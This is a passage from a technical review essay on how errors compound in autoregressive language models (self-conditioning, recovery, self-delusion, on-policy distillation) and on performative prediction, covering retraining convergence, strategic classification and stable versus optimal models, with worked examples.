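Escaping exponential decay therefore requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, not just to be small. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but they have not fitted their model to data.

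The assumption that errors are permanent is weaker still. A model may write that 17 × 24 is 398, check the sum and correct it to 408. Commenters in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* point out that the chance of a wrong final answer rises with the mistake and falls with the correction, whereas the formula only allows it to rise. A defender of LeCun could reply that "398" never took the text outside the set of correct answers, because the model could still correct it. But then e is the rate of errors the model can't recover from, and counting its visible mistakes doesn't measure that rate.

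Recovery can make a large difference, as in the earlier track example. Miranda proposes testing whether a model with recovery fits real success rates better than LeCun's formula. Some theorists still leave recovery out. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for instance, assumes that later tokens never undo an error.

One commenter defends a narrower version of the argument, based on behavior cloning. Models should recover well from mistakes that people often make and correct in writing, such as grammatical errors. They should do worse where people publish only the finished product, as with scientific papers, because the training text, like the careful driver's recordings, then contains few examples of recovery. Drift would therefore depend on the training data and not only on length.

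### Planting errors in a model's history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that separates drift from difficulty. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning. Nearly all the models they tested got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

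They also scored each turn separately, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early error therefore did not automatically make later updates count as wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell as the runs went on, so the error rate was not constant.

Long inputs may be harder to process whatever they contain, or a model may make more errors because its input contains its own earlier errors. To tell these two causes apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers in the conversation history with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

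When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which shows the effect of length. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But when Sinha and colleagues raised the share of planted errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily, even in the largest models, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models are better at continuing a text the way it began, which may include repeating its mistakes.

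Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. Their other explanation is that the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers when they reasoned about a new one.

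Other remedies gave mixed results:

- Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.
- Asking models to recheck their totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window, the limit on how much they can read at once. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new errors while checking.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably. This works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs, which is not true of most tasks.

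Sinha and colleagues point out that, by the same formula behind LeCun's pessimism, a small gain in accuracy on a short test can mean a large gain in the length of task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are permanent, the model has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, extends this length tenfold, from 69 steps to 693.

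### Do errors breed errors outside the running-sum task?

Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted errors, because a hard task can cause both early and late mistakes.

Later experiments directly changed the earlier text that the model reads. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied how much of a model's earlier answer was correct and found that this strongly affected how correct the rest was. Length again had a separate effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models failed attempts at problems from eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10% to 20%, and the new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. Neither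 outside feedback nor successful self-checking fully removed the effect.

This last result limits how far we can generalize from the reasoning models in the running-sum task. Those models could ignore their old answers and work from the new input, but a model trying to improve a failed solution has to read it closely, so reasoning may protect it less.

A model can repeat a failed tool call even after being told that it failed. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models wrote the exact failed call on 19% of items after the failure, compared with 0% before the attempt. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the text. The error message made little difference, though it slightly increased the repetition on one benchmark.

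*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) searched models' internal activity for the source of such effects. In each model, an earlier answer influenced answers to different questions largely through a single direction in that activity. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the influence, while removing a random direction left most of it.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for an error rate that feeds on itself. If the rate in a clean text is q, and each earlier error adds c to the chance of a new one, then the chance of an error at step t is roughly

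q(1 + c)^(t−1).

With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the chance of an error rises from 0.1% at the first step to about 2% at step 300. The formula has not been fitted to data and does not include recovery from errors, so it only illustrates how fast errors could grow.

The evidence on whether agents recover from their own errors is mixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error went on to recover from 56.8% of later ones, including 76.0% of those of the same type as the first and 47.5% of those of a different type. Recovery is evidently common enough to rule out a model in which every error is permanent, but it is far from reliable.

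### What long tasks reveal

If errors always accumulated as LeCun's formula predicts, agents could not do long pieces of work. The research group METR measures this ability in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by recording how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put this time horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

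In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). If a run takes 100,000 tokens, LeCun's formula gives an even chance of success only if the per-token error rate e is below 7 in a million. Agents make visible mistakes far more often than that, so they must be correcting many of them or making mistakes that don't matter.

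The pattern of failures also fits the formula badly. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from random slips at a fixed rate per token, tasks of similar length would have similar success rates. The large differences suggest that the kind of task matters more than the number of tokens.

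These measurements are an imperfect test of drift. A time horizon is measured in human working time, and agents often take fewer steps than people do. Some successes are also spurious. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours in the previous test set. Agents can also run programs, read error messages and start again, which gives them information that a model writing without interruption lacks. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between models with and without a reliable checker. LeCun could count such a checker as part of the redesign he called for, but the model would still generate tokens one at a time.

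### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

A model can also go wrong when it has copied its training data perfectly. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one, so the opened box always contains the prize in recordings of the expert.

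A model trained on these recordings has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It correctly picks each box with probability 1/2. But once its choice is part of the text, the model predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in its training data held one, even though the true chance is still 1/2. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew something, and the model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

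The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which means updating on the action's results but not on the fact that the model chose it. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. The two calculations are:

Action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a).

Action as intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

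The second leaves out P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would have chosen a. In the box example, the probability that the prize is in the chosen box then stays at 1/2 until the model looks inside.

In a longer example, a player faces five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model happens to play machine 3 and keeps losing. Its estimate of the chance that machine 3 is the best develops as follows:

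| | Own choice as evidence | Own choice as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After losing once | 33% | 8% |
| After losing five times in a row | 89% | 0.1% |

The expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best, while a loss is a third as likely on the best machine as on any other. Each losing play of a machine therefore doubles the odds that that machine, rather than any given other, is the best, so the model becomes more confident in it with each loss. Ortega and colleagues simulated each method three times for 20 rounds. When the model treated its choices as evidence, two runs settled on a wrong machine, and one of them played it in 19 rounds and won only 5 times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, all three runs came to favor the best machine.

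The same reasoning may explain self-conditioning. In human-written text, several wrong answers are good evidence that the author is careless and will make more mistakes. A model that treats its own wrong answers the same way will predict more of them. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe a drift toward a personality that makes errors, but did not test whether this is the cause.

More recordings of the expert cannot correct a delusion that arises because the expert knew something the model doesn't. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act and then training it to predict what the informed expert would have done in its place. DAgger collects its labels in much the same way, but it corrects for imperfect copying, so it becomes less useful as the copy improves. Corrections for the expert's hidden knowledge stay necessary however much data the model has. The problem is small when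 the text reveals what the expert knew, because the model then has little to guess.

### Training on the student's own text

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. A smaller student model learns from a stronger teacher, as Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) proposed in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. The student writes an answer, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. Training minimizes

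E[ Σ_t D(teacher's probabilities after y_<t, student's probabilities after y_<t) ], with y written by the student.

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In ordinary distillation, y comes from the teacher or from a fixed collection of texts, so the student is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. The general method can also mix these texts with the student's own output.

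Suppose the student has written "She was born in London," and gives "England" and "France" a probability of 0.5 each as the next word, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. One common choice for D averages the logarithm of the student's probability divided by the teacher's, weighted by the student's probabilities. The penalty is then 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. Reducing this penalty pushes the student toward "England," whereas scheduled sampling would have pushed it toward "France."

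A teacher model can label every token, which removes much of the labor that limits DAgger with human experts. But its labels may be poor where the student has gone wrong, because flaws in the student's answer may also affect the teacher's predictions, as they did for the models in the planted-error experiments. A teacher that sees only the student's text also lacks the hidden knowledge that Ortega and colleagues' expert supplies, so it too may treat the student's guesses as evidence. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines where the method helps and where it hurts, and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) also studies its limits.

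## Does retraining settle when predictions change outcomes?

Unlike in imitation learning, the right answer can change when people react to a forecast. Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. Grunberg and Modigliani disagreed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can, and argued that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with it. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts the same year.

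Suppose some voters back the underdog, so a published forecast of p gives a candidate a vote share of 0.6 − 0.2p. A forecast of 60% leads to a result of 48%, but a forecast of 50% leads to exactly 50%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell Simon's proof that there is always a forecast that matches the result. On a square plot with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where the forecast equals the result. For forecasts of several numbers at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion.

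The theorem assumes that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Suppose instead that a candidate wins 55% after any forecast below 50%, but gets 45% after a forecast of 50% or more because complacent supporters stay at home. Then no forecast comes true. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors consider continuous reactions so unrealistic that the theorem rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different obstacle. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

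The 1954 argument also doesn't give a method for finding the right forecast. One method is to use each result as the next forecast. In the underdog example, a pollster who publishes 60% sees a result of 48%, publishes 48% next time and sees 50.4%, then publishes 50.4% and sees 49.92%. Nobody can rerun an election like this, but a bank that retrains its lending model every year does something similar.

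### From one forecast to a trained model

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, saying "I apologize" performs an act instead of describing one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three ways in which performative prediction differs from the 1954 problem. First, a model makes a separate forecast for each person, and these individual forecasts cause the change. Second, people may change their features (the model's inputs) as well as their outcomes. Third, the model may be too simple to forecast perfectly even if nobody reacts, so the goal is the best available fit.

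In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, the distribution map D links a model with parameters θ to the data D(θ) that it produces. Retraining takes the data that the present model has produced and finds the parameters that fit them best:

G(θ) = the φ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Repeated risk minimization applies this rule repeatedly: θ_(t+1) = G(θ_t). A model is performatively stable if G(θ) = θ. In the invented loan figures at the start, the 10% forecast is stable, because 10% of borrowers then default and a new fit returns 10%. A team can check a deployed model for stability by refitting it to the data collected since deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce never contradict them, even if another model would have a lower loss on the data it would produce.

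Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on how much the data change when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data with the earth mover's distance. The distance between two distributions, each treated as a pile of earth with a total weight of 1, is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is weight times distance moved. If half of a bank's applicants have one credit card and half have three, and a new model leads the second group to open a fourth, the distribution has moved by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

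The sensitivity κ limits this movement. For any two models θ and θ′,

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ κ × ‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. If κ is 0, the data ignore the model and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem also needs two properties of the loss. Its gradient, or slope with respect to the parameters, changes by at most β when an example moves by one unit (smoothness). The loss is also strongly convex, so its slope rises by at least γ for each unit that the parameters move away from the minimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that

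‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (κβ/γ) × ‖θ − θ′‖.

If κ is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The proof compares what happens when a team retrains two different models:

1. Let the two models θ and θ′ be a distance d apart. Their data distributions are then at most κd apart.
2. G(θ′) is the best fit to the data from θ′, so the average slope there is zero. (This assumes that the best fit is not at the edge of the allowed range, a case that takes slightly more work.) Now keep the model G(θ′) but switch to the data from θ. The data move by at most κd, so the slope is now at most βκd.
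3. By strong convexity, a point with a slope of at most βκd lies within βκd/γ of the minimum. On the data from θ, that minimum is G(θ). The two retrained models are therefore at most (κβ/γ)d apart.
4. If κβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings the two closer together. Let one of them be a stable model, which retraining leaves where it is, and the other has to approach it. Two different stable models can't exist, because retraining would have to bring them closer while moving neither. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is one.

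After t rounds, the remaining distance is at most (κβ/γ)^t times the starting distance. If κβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 0.99, the same reduction can take 688 rounds, or 688 years for a bank that retrains once a year.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the process with a biased coin. A feature x is either 1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θx. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.2x + κθx, so the coin follows the forecast to a degree set by κ. Retraining under squared loss gives G(θ) = 0.2 + κθ. With κ = 0.2 and a start at θ = 0, the rounds for x = 1 are:

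| Model θ | Forecast of heads | True chance once the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| 0.2496 | 74.96% | 74.992% |

The models approach θ = 0.25, where the forecast and the true chance are both 75%. Here β and γ are both 2, so the theorem's factor is 0.2, and the distance to 0.25 does shrink to a fifth of its previous value each round.

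The theorem assumes that the team sees the whole distribution D(θ) in each round. If the team retrains on samples instead, Perdomo and colleagues show that the models settle in a small region around the stable one, provided κ is below half the usual limit. The number of samples needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of measurements in each example. With eleven measurements (ten features and one outcome), halving the size of the region takes about 2,000 times as many samples.

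### How retraining fails

Suppose a model makes a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This could happen if a school helps only the students it expects to drop out, and students drop out exactly when they get no help. A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the retrained model forecasts 1, which produces an outcome of 0. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, each as wrong as possible, and no stable model exists. Forecasts just below and just above 0.5 produce outcomes that differ by 1, so this distribution map has no finite κ.

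Retraining can also fail when outcomes respond smoothly and only very slightly to the model. Take the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y be κθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the lowest loss on those data is at θ = −1. That model makes y negative, and the lowest loss is then at θ = 1. Retraining jumps between the two ends for any κ above 0, although θ = 0 is stable. The loss is linear in θ, so γ is 0, and a change in the sign of y moves the best fit from one end of the range to the other. In ordinary supervised learning, strong convexity mainly makes training faster, but here convergence can depend on it.

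Perdomo and colleagues give similar counterexamples for the other two conditions. One has a loss with a sharp corner, which makes retraining jump back and forth however small κ is. The other has an outcome of 1 + κθ and uses squared loss, for which γ/β is 1. With κ = 1.5, the stable model is θ = −2, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, moving further from −2 each time. With κ = 1, every round adds 1 to θ, so there is no stable model.

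This last example works only if the range of parameters is unbounded. If the range is bounded, and κ is finite, and the loss is continuous and convex, then a stable model always exists, by an argument much like the one from 1954. Even then, retraining may never reach the stable model.

### When people game the model

In strategic classification, people change their features to get a better decision. Hardt and other researchers introduced the problem in 2016 as a Stackelberg game, in which an institution first commits to a public rule. Each person then picks the features that give the greatest benefit after subtracting the effort or expense of the change. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) reviews later work and separates gaming, such as switching schools to get a better class rank, from real improvement, such as studying more.

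Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which these responses determine D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues use a simple version for loans. Each applicant wants a low score θ·x, and moving the features from x to x′ costs ‖x′ − x‖²/(2κ). Setting the derivative of score plus cost to zero gives

x′ = x − κθ.

If the bank changes its parameters by some amount, every applicant's features move by at most κ times that amount, so κ is also the sensitivity. A large κ means applicants can change their features easily.

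A simulation tested this rule using real credit records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of their ten features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. These changes did not affect their chance of default, so every change was gaming. Retraining a logistic regression settled within a few rounds when κ was small but never settled when κ was large.

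The simulation also suggests that retraining can settle even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The penalty that the researchers added to the loss made γ about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the guarantee covers only values of κ below about 0.027. At that limit, applicants shift a feature with a coefficient of 1 by less than 3% of its standard deviation. Of the tested values, only κ = 0.01 met the condition. Perdomo and colleagues also tried taking a single gradient step per deployment instead of fully refitting the model. This also converged for small κ, although none of the tested values met the stricter condition in their proof.

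The simulation used a formula to generate applicants' reactions, so it shows how retraining behaves if applicants respond this way, but not whether they do. Podimata notes that real people rarely have full information about the rule used to judge them.

A bank could always meet the theorem's condition by adding a heavy enough penalty, which raises γ. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that this can eliminate the meaningful solutions. A heavy penalty on large parameters, for example, pulls them all towards zero, so the model gives nearly every applicant the same score.

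### Neural networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But the loss is usually convex in the network's predictions, as squared error is. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Borrowers, for example, react to the score they get, and two networks with very different parameters can give the same scores.

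Retraining provably converges if the loss is strongly convex in the predictions, the slope of the loss is bounded, and similar predictions lead to similar data. If averaging any two available models always gives another available model, the predictions converge to a unique stable set. Otherwise, as with most real networks, they reach a small region around a stable classifier.

In exchange, they need a stricter measure of how far the data move, the chi-squared divergence. It compares how likely each example is under two distributions, and it is infinite if one of them produces examples that the other never does. It is infinite in the credit simulation because each of the 18,357 records shifts slightly whenever the model changes, even though the earth mover's distance between the old and new data is small.

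Mofakhami and colleagues instead model people who try again after a rejection, such as a social media user who rewrites a blocked post. The classifier rejects each example with a probability that depends on its prediction, and a new draw from the original data replaces each rejected example. This can change how common each kind of example is, but it can't create new kinds. In tests that simulated this reaction on real data, retrained neural networks settled on stable classifiers.

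### Worlds that remember, and outside change

With a distribution map, the data distribution depends only on the deployed model, but borrowers may still be repaying expensive loans they took out under last year's model. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), Brown, Hod and Kalemaj replace the map with a transition rule, in which the new distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution. They extend the convergence results of Perdomo and colleagues to this setting.

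Memory can slow convergence, as the coin example shows. Suppose that in each round the coin's bias moves only halfway from its present value to the one that the current model would eventually produce. Starting from θ = 0.2, retraining gives 0.22, 0.232 and 0.2392. These values still approach 0.25, but the remaining distance falls by 40% per round instead of 80%.

In Lee and Zrnic's model, a share α of the data drifts for reasons unrelated to the predictions, which lowers the contraction factor from κβ/γ to (1 − α)κβ/γ. If κβ/γ is 1.2, the original theorem does not guarantee convergence, but with α = 0.25 the factor is 0.9 and each round of retraining moves the model closer to the stable point. But the outside drift also moves the stable point, so the model may never settle.

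### How certain is the stable point?

When a stable model represents a policy, such as a tax rate or a credit cutoff, officials may want to know how precisely they have estimated it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) proved a central limit theorem for retraining under the same condition, κ < γ/β, in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. With n examples per round, the estimated model differs from the one that unlimited data would give by a roughly normal error, whose spread shrinks as 1/√n.

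Each round of retraining adds new sampling error and carries over some of the old, because the previous model's error affected the data used to train the next model. In the coin example, each round multiplies the old error by 0.2. If every round also adds an error of variance σ², the total variance approaches σ²/(1 − 0.2²), or 1.04σ², so earlier errors hardly matter. With a factor of 0.9, the total variance approaches 5.3σ², and an analyst who treated the latest data set as an ordinary sample would be far too confident.

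To calculate the spread in practice, a team has to know how the model affects the data. Li and colleagues suggest learning this by deploying slightly altered versions of the model, for example by charging different prices in different local markets. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) covers cases where several institutions deploy models that affect one another's data.

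### Beyond the threshold

When κβ/γ is above 1 and retraining fails, a cleverer method is unlikely to find the stable model efficiently in general. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, even when κβ/γ is only slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which always exists but which nobody knows how to find efficiently. The result holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the parameters.

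The proof uses squared loss and a single outcome vector z = g(θ). Retraining then sets the new θ to g(θ), so a stable model is exactly a fixed point of g, a point that g leaves unchanged. If h is any function whose fixed points are hard to find, g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λh(θ) has the same fixed points, so finding a stable model is just as hard. A small λ keeps the sensitivity close to 1. This is a worst-case result about models with many parameters. With one parameter and a continuous reaction, repeatedly halving the range finds a stable model quickly.

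In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the obstacle by letting the institution use several models and pick one at random for each prediction. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They prove that any no-regret algorithm generates a stable mixture, whatever the distribution map. Their argument resembles the one behind DAgger. Each model's loss is measured on the data it produced, so low regret matches the definition of a stable mixture. They then only need to show that sampling errors average out.

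As with DAgger, retraining on all past data has no regret if the loss is strongly convex. In the threshold example, a first forecast of 0 is followed by 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, and the forecasts approach 0.5. Their squared loss approaches 0.25, whereas retraining on only the latest data has a loss of 1 in every round. The pooled outcomes are half zeros and half ones, so no fixed forecast has a loss below 0.25 on them. A mixture that picks one of the past models at random for each applicant is therefore stable, though none of those models is stable alone. Its practical drawback is that two identical applicants may get different forecasts.

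This method can require many deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) note that a large platform may gather hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. For convex losses, their algorithm needs about d·log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and δ is how far the mixture may be from stable. After each deployment, it discards a large part of the remaining range of parameters. With d = 10 and δ = 0.001, this is about 69 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors, compared with about a million for the earlier guarantee for convex losses. That could still take two or three years, and the theorem assumes that people's reactions to a given model stay the same throughout.

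If κβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the parameters in such a mixture is itself a stable model. No earlier method had a guarantee with finite data when κβ/γ is exactly 1. The mixture results matter most where the assumption of weak, smooth reactions fails. Farina and Perdomo think it fails in many real settings, because doctors and schools often act only when a prediction crosses a cutoff.

Randomizing also answers the question from 1954 without assuming continuity. In the example of the complacent supporters, a pollster who chose at random between forecasts of 49.9% and 50% would see results of 55% and 45% respectively, and would be almost exactly right on average. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that when forecasts affect only outcomes and not features, an efficient method can always produce forecasts that are accurate in this average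 sense, even within many subgroups. But Perdomo showed that such a forecaster can have the highest performative risk (average loss on the data its forecasts produce) of any model under comparison.

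## Is a stable model also a good one?

A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces, but another model might have a lower performative risk, meaning a lower expected loss on the data that it would produce. The model with the lowest performative risk is called performatively optimal. In the biased-coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, the stable model's forecasts are accurate, but the optimal model has a lower risk because its forecasts are exaggerated.

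### Why exaggeration pays

As before, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θx, where x is 1 or −1. The true chance is 0.5 + sx, where the true slope s = 0.2 + 0.2θ depends on the model. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the average squared loss is

p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

The term p(1 − p) measures how unpredictable the coin is. It is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as the outcome becomes certain. The term (p − f)² measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. For both values of x, the two terms equal 1/4 − s² and (s − θ)², so the performative risk is

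1/4 − s² + (s − θ)² = 1/4 − 2sθ + θ² = 1/4 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

This is lowest at θ = 1/3. The table compares that model with the stable one and with the ordinary solution, θ = 0.2, which ignores the model's effect on the coin. The forecasts are for x = 1:

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | True chance | p(1 − p) | (p − f)² | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1924 | 0.0016 | 0.1940 |
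| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has a slope of 0.333, but the true slope is only 0.267. The model's high forecast pushes the coin further towards heads, which makes the outcome easier to predict. This lowers the loss by more than the error in the probability raises it.

Under squared loss, the best forecast of a fixed probability is the probability itself. That no longer holds when the forecast moves the probability. Raising the stable model's forecast from 75% to 76% raises the true chance to 75.2%. The error adds 0.00006 to the loss, but the outcome also becomes more predictable, which lowers the loss by 0.00100. If the coin's probability moved away from the forecast instead (κ = −0.2), the optimal model would understate the slope, giving 0.143 when the true slope is 0.171. A different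 scoring rule can sometimes make accurate forecasts optimal again.

### How far apart can they be?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within

2Lκ/γ

of every optimal one. L is the most that the loss can change when an example moves by one unit, and κ and γ are the sensitivity and strong convexity from the convergence theorem. The proof compares the two models, a distance d apart, on the stable model's data:

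1. The stable model is the best fit to these data, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on them is higher by at least γd²/2.
2. Switching the optimal model to its own data moves the distribution by at most κd, which lowers its loss by at most Lκd.
3. On its own data, the optimal model must do at least as well as the stable one. The reduction therefore has to cover the gap, so Lκd ≥ γd²/2, and d ≤ 2Lκ/γ.

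If people barely react, or the loss barely depends on their reactions, the stable model is nearly optimal. In the coin example, θ can range from 0 to 0.5 if we start at an even forecast and keep forecasts below 100%. L is then 1 and γ is 2, so the theorem guarantees that the stable model is within 0.2 of the optimum. The true distance is 0.083, but the guarantee allows the optimum to be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.45, most of the range. A related result limits the difference in risk to 0.44, about a hundred times the real difference of 0.004.

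Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that a stable model can be the worst one available. Their example has the loss −βθz + γθ²/2, with z = κθ. We can read θ as the size of an investor's bet, z as the return, which the bet pushes up, and the last term as the cost of holding the bet. If β = γ = 1, κ = 0.75 and θ lies between −1 and 1, the performative risk is −0.25θ², so the largest bets are best and the stable bet, θ = 0, is worst.

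Retraining treats the last return as fixed and chooses θ to match it. An investor who starts with the best bet, 1, moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and eventually to 0. The convergence theorem applies because κβ/γ is below 1, but here it guarantees convergence to the worst bet. The distance theorem gives an upper bound of 1.5, which rules out no allowed bet because they are all within 1 of 0. With a wider range of bets, the loss from settling on the stable bet can be as large as we like.

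### Why the optimum is hard to find

Performative risk can be concave, shaped like a hill, even when the loss is strongly convex and retraining converges. If b is the coin's slope when the model has no effect, the model's risk is 1/4 − 2bθ + (1 − 2κ)θ², which is concave when κ is above 1/2. With b = 0.02, κ = 0.6 and θ limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, retraining converges to θ = 0.05, where the risk is 0.2475, close to the top of the hill. The best model is at θ = 0.5, with a risk of 0.18. It forecasts heads with certainty when x = 1, though the true chance is 82%. But a search that starts at θ = −0.2 and always moves downhill ends at θ = −0.5, where the risk is 0.22.

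An optimal model is also hard to recognize. A team can check whether a model is stable by refitting it to the data it produces. But Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to confirm the model is optimal, the team has to know how every alternative would perform on the data it would itself produce. If the team can simulate people's reactions accurately, it can compare the models in simulation. Otherwise it has to deploy models to learn how people react, and methods for doing this differ in how much they assume beforehand.

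### Modeling the reaction

Miller and colleagues proved that performative risk is convex if κ is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the data meet a condition called mixture dominance. Suppose a bank deploys a model partway between two others. Under mixture dominance, any fixed model's average loss on the resulting data is no higher than on the corresponding mix of the data those two models would produce. The coin example meets this condition, and its risk stops being convex when κ exceeds γ/(2β), which is 1/2.

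If a forecast of an election margin shifts the result by an amount proportional to the model's parameters, the performative risk under squared loss is convex however large the shift. Convexity makes the optimum easier to find, but the stable model can still have a higher risk than the optimum. Suppose an outcome averages 10 whatever the forecast, but its standard deviation is half the forecast. The stable forecast is 10, while the optimal one is 8, because a lower forecast makes the outcome less variable.

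When the risk is convex, a team can search for its minimum by deploying small random variations of the model and comparing their losses. For a model with d parameters, getting within Δ of that minimum takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples, or about a million when d = 10 and Δ = 0.01.

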